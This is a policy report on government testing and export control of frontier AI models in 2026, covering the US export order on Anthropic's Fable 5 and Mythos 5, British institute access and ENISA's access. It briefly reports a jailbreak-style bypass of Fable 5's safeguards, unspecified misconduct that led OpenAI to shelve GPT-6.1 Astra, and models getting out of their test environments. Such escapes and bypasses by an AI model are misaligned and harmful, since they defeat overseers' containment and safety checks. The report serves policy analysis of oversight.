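Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without pre-release testing by the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed such testing of an Anthropic model, though American bodies had received it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

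On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York, where Burnham was promoting the institute as a leader in AI safety. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026) in *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK*.

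| Model | Developer | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly withheld until US tests were complete |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly withheld until US tests were complete |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test by 12 October |

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that the government had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". But the institute had tested Astra, which OpenAI rated a critical cyber risk, a few weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

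The British government replied that the risks cross borders and no country could tackle them alone. In his letter, de Zoete also stressed the value of trust built with the developers. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes him as writing that these relationships let the institute test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". By that standard, failing to test the cheaper GPT-6 Luna would matter less than failing to test Mythos 5.1.

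Washington's position is defensible. A model with its safeguards removed is a powerful tool for attack, and each extra tester is another place where someone could steal access. A government that sees the model first can also start repairing its own networks first. But Britain has the same need to repair its networks, and its testers had more money than CAISI and a longer public record of results. The NSA may have more expertise than either, though it does not publish its findings.

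Testing in sequence also uses up time that defenders need. They have roughly five months before open-weight models catch up. If the United States takes its full 30 days and Britain then takes another 30, two of those months pass before any outside partner can use the model to fix anything. Testing at the same time would take one month, and the two governments could still agree that American agencies get the results first.

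The White House restored Britain's access to new AI models in October. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that it did so after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. On 12 October, he announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list the others, so it is unclear whether the institute has ever received Mythos 5.1.

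This arrangement still appears to be in place in December. It depends on the same voluntary agreements, and the White House could repeat its request at any time. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

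### What a test can change

There appears to be no public case of a CAISI or UK AISI test stopping or delaying a release. The clearest delay of the autumn was OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) attributes to the company's internal testing. Government testers may well have privately persuaded developers to strengthen safeguards. NIST expects its agreements to lead to voluntary improvements, but its announcement gives no examples, and outsiders can no longer look for them in CAISI's published evaluations.

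The US government has had a more visible effect on who gets access to a model. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and wrote that it was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. TecnoAndroid reports an allegation that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. Test results may have influenced these decisions, but a government could make the same choices for diplomatic or commercial reasons, and without published results outsiders cannot tell which reasons applied.

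Current tests also miss some serious faults. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only whether an agent reached the right result. An agent might book the correct flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would see only by examining every step. A test that scores a model on whether it takes over a simulated network would probably not reveal the kind of misconduct that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

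A company that declines a British test faces few consequences. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the institute's director had to explain the gap in testing to Parliament, and Anthropic's American partners kept using the model. American participation is also voluntary, but refusing is riskier. Mondaq warns that it could damage a company's reputation and attract national security scrutiny, so the scheme may be close to mandatory in practice. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The government also has compulsory powers, and the Commerce Department had already used them in June to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models.

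This helps explain Anthropic's behaviour in September. No known law required it to keep its models from the British institute, but it appears to have done as the White House wished. Britain could rely only on its relationship with Anthropic, which mattered less to the company than staying on good terms with Washington.

The US government has meanwhile encouraged companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page voluntary accord at the White House. They promised internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards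 they will use.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and companies agreed on 3 December that each company would form its team and hire its auditor by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Outside auditors could add staff and expertise that CAISI lacks. But the companies will apparently hire these auditors, can limit what they see and can replace them, so an auditor who recommends delaying a model would risk losing the client.

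## The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave officials no way to stop a company from releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to forbid Anthropic to give any foreign national access to two models. These were Claude Fable 5, which had been on general sale for three days, and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

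### From launch to shutdown

The government knew about the 9 June launch in advance. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours together trying to get past the model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reports that people close to the matter told the *Financial Times* that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch.

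On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call about something else and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He stressed that he was worried about every developer's frontier models. Officials feared that the bypass gave the public dangerous hacking capabilities. Anthropic replied that rival models already on sale could do the same things.

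The two sides give different accounts of the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday in which the administration tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

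The administration's defence depends on Anthropic having had time to act. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the government issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. If the company's account is right, it had an afternoon to deal with the kind of fault that security experts told the *Financial Times* takes weeks to repair, so its only real choice that day was whether to withdraw the model.

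Officials were also uneasy about who already had Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The two figures together roughly match the 150 new members Anthropic had announced on 2 June, so the government may have approved only about two thirds of them in advance. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report probably triggered the order but was not the only reason for it.

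### How using a model became an export

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through public rules that list goods, technologies and destinations. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before publishing a broader rule. A letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had needed to review the letter covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and none formally had.

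Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The export regulations let Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the 2018 power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

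The letter's scope is hard to reconcile with the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries. Lutnick demanded a licence for exports to "any destination worldwide" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), which covers Canada and Denmark as well as Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported attack capabilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but knows of no precedent for extending that concern to all foreigners.

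Nationality mattered because of the deemed export doctrine. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Releasing controlled technology to a Polish engineer working in California on a temporary visa therefore counts as exporting it to Poland.

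It is much less clear what a company releases when someone sends a question to a model on its servers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers several possibilities. The weights are plainly technology, but users never receive them, so a rule on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. The model's answers might also count as technology, since the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and an exploit could be such information. That reading would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all answers only if the filters could not be trusted. The broadest theory is that access to a running model is itself an export.

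Commerce seems to have relied on the broadest theory, which contradicts its past advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

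The department's best argument would be that access slowly gives the technology away, because a rival can copy a model by training another one on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the rule on deemed exports. The analogy is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but weaker as a policy argument, because Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers copy its models in this way.

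Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The company claimed that the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week after the suit was filed, and no court appears to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

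### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic wrote that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Online services can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but this does not distinguish a German in Texas from an American there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the problem extends to coding tools, automated agents and sales platforms that pass requests to the model in the background. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees and contractors.

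With more time, Anthropic could have asked for passports, as it now does for some security researchers. But the order took effect immediately, and violating it risked criminal and civil penalties. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been the people best able to repair the safeguards.

### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic flew technical staff to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, later negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei kept his distance, and that people familiar with the talks credited this arrangement with reducing friction.

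On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The more dangerous model returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

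| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with partners abroad still waiting |

Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The classifier stopped the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also meant that Fable 5 would refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

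Anthropic also reported that CAISI, the department's testing centre, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed its officials. CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

The rest of the settlement had little to do with the particular fault. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The June executive order had invited developers to offer some of this voluntarily, but Anthropic made its promises while its two best models were under an export ban, or just after the ban ended.

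Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. The scale would measure how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have made the June dispute easier to manage. Commerce and Anthropic would still have disagreed, but about a score on a known test. The government could also have agreed beforehand which scores call for a repair and which for a shutdown.

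On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it limited the release to partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. One person familiar with the June events described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

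### Allies without notice

The order made no exception for allies. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO among the bodies that lost access without notice or a return date, and the order also delayed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which had just negotiated it. Tools built on Fable 5 stopped working for hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

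Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few of its users can have depended on it heavily. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) expected little short-term harm to Europe's economy, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and most work did not need the strongest model. He made an exception for some cyber defence, the work Anthropic had originally shared Mythos for. A power company halfway through searching its code for flaws had to stop or continue with a weaker tool, while attackers were under no such restriction.

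The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Britain seems to have had no warning of the order, even though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was about to meet Trump at the G7 summit in Evian, France.

The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the danger from such models a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). The Commission then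 raised the matter with the White House; Anthropic could do little for its European partners until the US government agreed.

Politicians in the member states mostly argued for European alternatives. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it, according to Fortune (2026). Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued instead that Europe was better off without these models because their safeguards were too weak. Outside the EU, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, avoided blaming anyone and said the mistake would be to carry on without diversifying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

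Building a European equivalent would take years. Shamir points out that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggests that Europe could meanwhile gain leverage by hosting the data centres that American developers need. The French AI and Digital Council agrees in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that this might help in negotiations but warns that it would not prevent another shutdown. Lutnick's order bound Anthropic as an American company, so it would have applied equally to a server in Lyon.

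### A channel for warning and appeal

At a dinner on 15 June, G7 representatives raised with Lutnick the more modest idea of a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let allied countries or chosen companies keep access to the most advanced American models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, and nothing came of them that week. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a security gap between the countries inside it and everyone else. The article also lists emergency backchannels among the minimum arrangements that governments need for shared AI risks.

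The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group in which governments could settle disputes over export controls on AI. The United States would have some reason to join, because it cannot run an effective system of controls without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The existing international export-control bodies could not do this job, because they decide by consensus and take too long to update their lists.

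A working group that met every few months would have been too slow on 12 June, when even Anthropic had only hours. A government that fears an attack will not wait for 27 member states to comment. A useful channel would need a duty officer on each side and a rule agreed in advance, for example that public cyber agencies keep their access for a fixed period unless they are themselves the concern. Even if the warning came only as the order took effect, defenders could save their work and switch to another model. Allies could then appeal within days, and would need to know what evidence would restore their access. The Commission addressed the EU's side of the problem of withdrawn access in July, in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI.

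### An emergency measure or a unilateral act?

The government had few other fast options. Its new scheme for reviewing models was voluntary and not yet operating. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States resorts to blunt measures because it has no standard process for assessing such a risk and no proportionate remedies. If the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared, a slower procedure could have let attackers use it for weeks.

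Anthropic had also spent two months describing models of this class as too dangerous for the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought the company had given the government its legal case. Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

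But the order restricted access by nationality, which did not match the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users that way, any American criminal could have kept using the bypass, while a Dutch hospital would have lost the model. Shamir thinks it plausible that officials wanted to stop everyone and used export law to do it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because it kept allied governments from using the model for cyber defence just when they were meant to be doing so.

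The government also took no action against rival models. An official told Axios that they did not reach Mythos's level. That may be true of the models' full abilities, but the bypass apparently did not unlock those. Anthropic later had other models repeat the work in Amazon's report, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the single exploit. These are the company's own tests, but Commerce has published nothing to contradict them.

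People suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over blacklisting the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order online as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The administration said the order was unrelated to that dispute. Anthropic said the letter did not give specific details of the security concern, which left the administration with little to cite in support of its denial.

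In April, Anthropic consulted US security agencies about who could use Mythos Preview, but it made the choice in private, favoured American organisations, and did not publish most of the names of those it chose. In June, Commerce also decided in private and favoured Americans, but its decision had more force because it took away tools already in use and was backed by criminal penalties. Nobody lost a tool they already had in April, and a rival can undo a company's restriction by releasing a similar model.

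Governments are supposed to make up for this by being accountable. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. They also asked whether Commerce had complied with the 2018 law, which they said requires the department to consult other agencies and give public notice before it identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler faced similar questions at a hearing in July, after both models had returned. He said the department had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, but did not describe that evaluation.

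The government turned to export law because it lacked a better tool, but that doesn't explain why the order was so broad. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and its approved partners' foreign employees two weeks later, and could have done so in the first letter. It could also have exempted allied cyber agencies and given Anthropic written reasons without losing any time. For future cases, Mayer Brown describes a more even-handed option under the existing regulations, in which Commerce could publish a temporary control with technical thresholds. The control would apply to every developer, and each would know in advance when a model needs a licence.

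From 30 June, with the order no longer in force, Anthropic did not need a licence to give Mythos 5 to partners abroad, but it continued to coordinate with the government on which of them could have it.

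## How the EU's cybersecurity agency got access

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was one of the foreign partners still waiting in July. Anthropic had agreed in principle around 1 June to admit it, less than two weeks before the US order. On 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Claude Mythos 5. Selected partners had received that model three months earlier, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) points out.

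### Who wanted the model

The loudest European demands came from the financial sector. In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called on the EU to demand access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The Bundesbank argued that without the model, banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had it.

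Euro area finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 4 May. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) reports that Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, wanted European companies to have access because such a model might find flaws in almost any institution, not only banks. Officials at the meeting complained that they were judging the danger from rumours.

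ENISA runs the EU's vulnerability database and advises national cyber agencies, so it has a direct interest in how many flaws these models will uncover. Its spokesperson told S&P Global that Mythos had put existing ways of disclosing and patching flaws "in question". The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote in May to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, asking for ENISA to get access.

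Others saw reasons to limit access. Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank's head, said in April that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to limit access for the time being (FStech's *Deutsche Bank chief downplays fears over Anthropic's Mythos*). Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that broad access could itself endanger banks, because the model's findings might overwhelm the teams that must act on them, as later happened to some open-source maintainers.

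### What European banks missed

In early May, senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access to Mythos. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley already had it, and Citigroup was using it for internal tests, according to the security news site teiss and The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reports that large American banks were repairing scores of weaknesses and sharing what they learned with smaller ones. US regulators paused cybersecurity examinations to give the banks time for the repairs.

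The Milan bank would have benefited a little anyway. Banks use much of the same commercial software, and Kolja Gabriel of the German banking association expected a series of updates as security firms used Mythos to find flaws. But an attacker can work out what a flaw was by comparing the program before and after an update. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* quotes Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) as saying this now takes about thirty minutes instead of weeks. A bank that installed updates once a month would therefore be exposed for most of that month. The Milan bank would also get no such updates for software it had written itself, and would have to search that software for flaws with weaker tools.

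Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's board for banking supervision, told banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". In the ECB's interview with him, *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), he advised them to search their systems with the AI tools they already had and to watch what banks with access were prioritizing. He also wanted them to fix minor flaws immediately, because Mythos could combine several into a serious attack. ActuIA notes that the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require banks to prepare for such attacks but give them no right to access Mythos.

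Access was also limited outside the EU. Most British banks still lacked Mythos in June, as FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* (2026) reports, and some banks outside the programme asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage.

European banks could also get a close substitute for Mythos Preview fairly soon. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the British AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to the business magazine Raconteur. OpenAI announced on 12 May that it was giving the Spanish bank BBVA access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, so BBVA had been at a disadvantage for about five weeks. Banks that OpenAI had not given access had to wait longer.

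### From the first meetings to September

By 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times, but it is unclear what the Commission had asked for. Schaefer (2026) writes in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that the Commission had been trying to get Mythos for weeks, while Landauro writes for Reuters that the two sides had not yet discussed access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model.

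OpenAI took advantage of the gap by offering the Commission GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the Commission confirmed on 11 May. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's "OpenAI for Countries" programme, had written to the Commission and the member states about an "OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan". The plan offered the model to vetted businesses, governments, cyber authorities and EU bodies, including the AI Office, according to Quartz. It also included security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. On 12 May OpenAI named BBVA, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica among the first companies to join, with dozens more to follow, according to Sandle's *OpenAI gives European companies access to its latest models to bolster resilience*.

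The plan fitted OpenAI's policy of wide access. It also made political sense, because the EU was considering at the time whether to regulate ChatGPT as a very large search engine. OpenAI wrote at the end of July, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), that under the plan it had worked with EU and national cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not say how many had joined or what they had fixed.

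Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA into Project Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). ENISA could not start until the EU had set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*).

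The two sides were still working on this when the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's newest models on 12 June. ENISA and Anthropic met on 18 June as they had arranged before the order, in San Francisco according to Leodex. Anthropic was now negotiating a delivery that the order prohibited. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* reports that the Commission did not say how the company could keep its offer. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, but the Commission did not announce that ENISA had the model until ten weeks later.

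The same announcement covered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had received within about a week of its release on 3 September. Anthropic took five months, but this comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the companies. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, so OpenAI was adding a model to an existing arrangement. Astra was also a commercial product, whereas Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general sale. It is not public when ENISA first used an OpenAI model, so outsiders cannot compare how long the two companies took to set up their first access.

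It is fairer to compare the developers' latest models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. The Commission's spokesman said that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### Why it took so long

Neither side has published the terms or a record of the talks, so the best guide to the causes is the timing.

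Anthropic's caution could explain the delay in the spring. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels soon after the launch, which gave the company a good reason to add testers slowly. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. But caution about ENISA itself does not explain the delay in the summer, because Anthropic had already agreed to give the agency access.

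American policy could help explain both periods. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations because it feared misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group did not yet exist. The June order then made access illegal for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the September announcement. After that, Anthropic kept consulting the government about partners abroad, which could account for much of the remaining time. There is no public record of when US officials approved ENISA, or whether Anthropic needed their approval. The British institute tested Mythos Preview in April, so US officials had not shut out every foreign body.

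The EU's own security arrangements also caused some of the delay. In early June, a source close to the talks said a framework for secure access had to come first, Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Three weeks earlier, a journalist had asked Regnier how the Commission would protect such a model from theft or misuse, and he had no specific answer.

This evidence is fairly strong because it does not make the European side look good, but it does not explain everything. ENISA was using OpenAI's models before the EU had finished the secure testing platform planned for the end of 2026, so the agency did not need that platform to start. Anthropic may have set stricter conditions than OpenAI, or ENISA may have wanted more than Anthropic first offered. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports months of argument over the nature and scope of the access.

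The Commission also took some time to decide who should receive a model. On 11 May it was still choosing between ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT, its digital policy department, which includes the AI Office. The choice matters to a developer because ENISA would use the model to help defenders, while the AI Office would soon be able to fine the developer. By the end of May Anthropic's offer named ENISA, so this uncertainty can explain a few weeks of delay at most, and there is no direct evidence that it held up the talks.

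If the EU had had a respected testing body, it might have received Mythos much earlier, as the British institute did. Law contrasted the institute's record with that of the AI Office, which he called "an unknown quantity". The European Commission conceded in July that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU.

Officials in the AI Office thought it had too few staff and too little authority to handle a major crisis, according to a Politico report cited by LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Brussels think tank CEPS argued that the office needed the ability to evaluate cyberattack capabilities itself, so that the EU would not have to queue for access. That ability would have helped in April, but perhaps not in September, when even the British institute had not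 received Mythos 5.1.

Legal pressure may have helped end the delay. Regnier said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. ENISA had access to the model less than six weeks after those powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the two were connected.

### What ENISA can do with Mythos

ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. It can test how well the model detects flaws or helps repair them, and use what it learns to advise national authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. The banks that had asked for Mythos in the spring did not get it through ENISA and still had to apply to Anthropic.

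ENISA got access to Mythos 5 by agreement. It does not enforce the AI Act, although The Next Web treated its access as one of the first examples of oversight under the Act. The Commission's July action plan distinguishes between testing a model for defence, in which ENISA checks whether the model is good at a particular security task, and evaluating it under the Act. An evaluation under the Act examines the risks a model poses and whether the developer's safeguards work, which takes different skills and resources. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 was too dangerous, it could warn the Commission, but it could not make Anthropic change or withdraw the model.

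It is also unclear which version of the model ENISA has. If it refuses more requests than the reduced-safeguard versions that American testers often receive, ENISA will learn less from its tests about how dangerous the model is.

ENISA appears to have published no results from its tests of Mythos 5 or Astra by early December. In November it released an assessment of cybersecurity in the EU, but this covers the two years to July 2026, before ENISA had access to either model. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that ENISA kept the threat level at "substantial" and was still working out how to take AI into account. No one has publicly confirmed that ENISA has since received Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

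The November assessment also suggests that Mythos would have solved only part of Europe's problem. Its survey found that 45% of companies that manage IT services for other organisations took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. A bank that depends on such a company would gain little from learning about a flaw a few weeks earlier.

Meanwhile, the Commission's AI Office has begun to build its own expertise. It has appointed a group that is led by the consulting firm Capgemini and includes France's national testing laboratory to develop tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to assess models on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. In October, the AI Office demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how their models had got out of their test environments, Hardwareluxx's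 *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. ENISA was testing models from both companies but had no power to make such a demand.

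## What the EU AI Act lets Brussels demand

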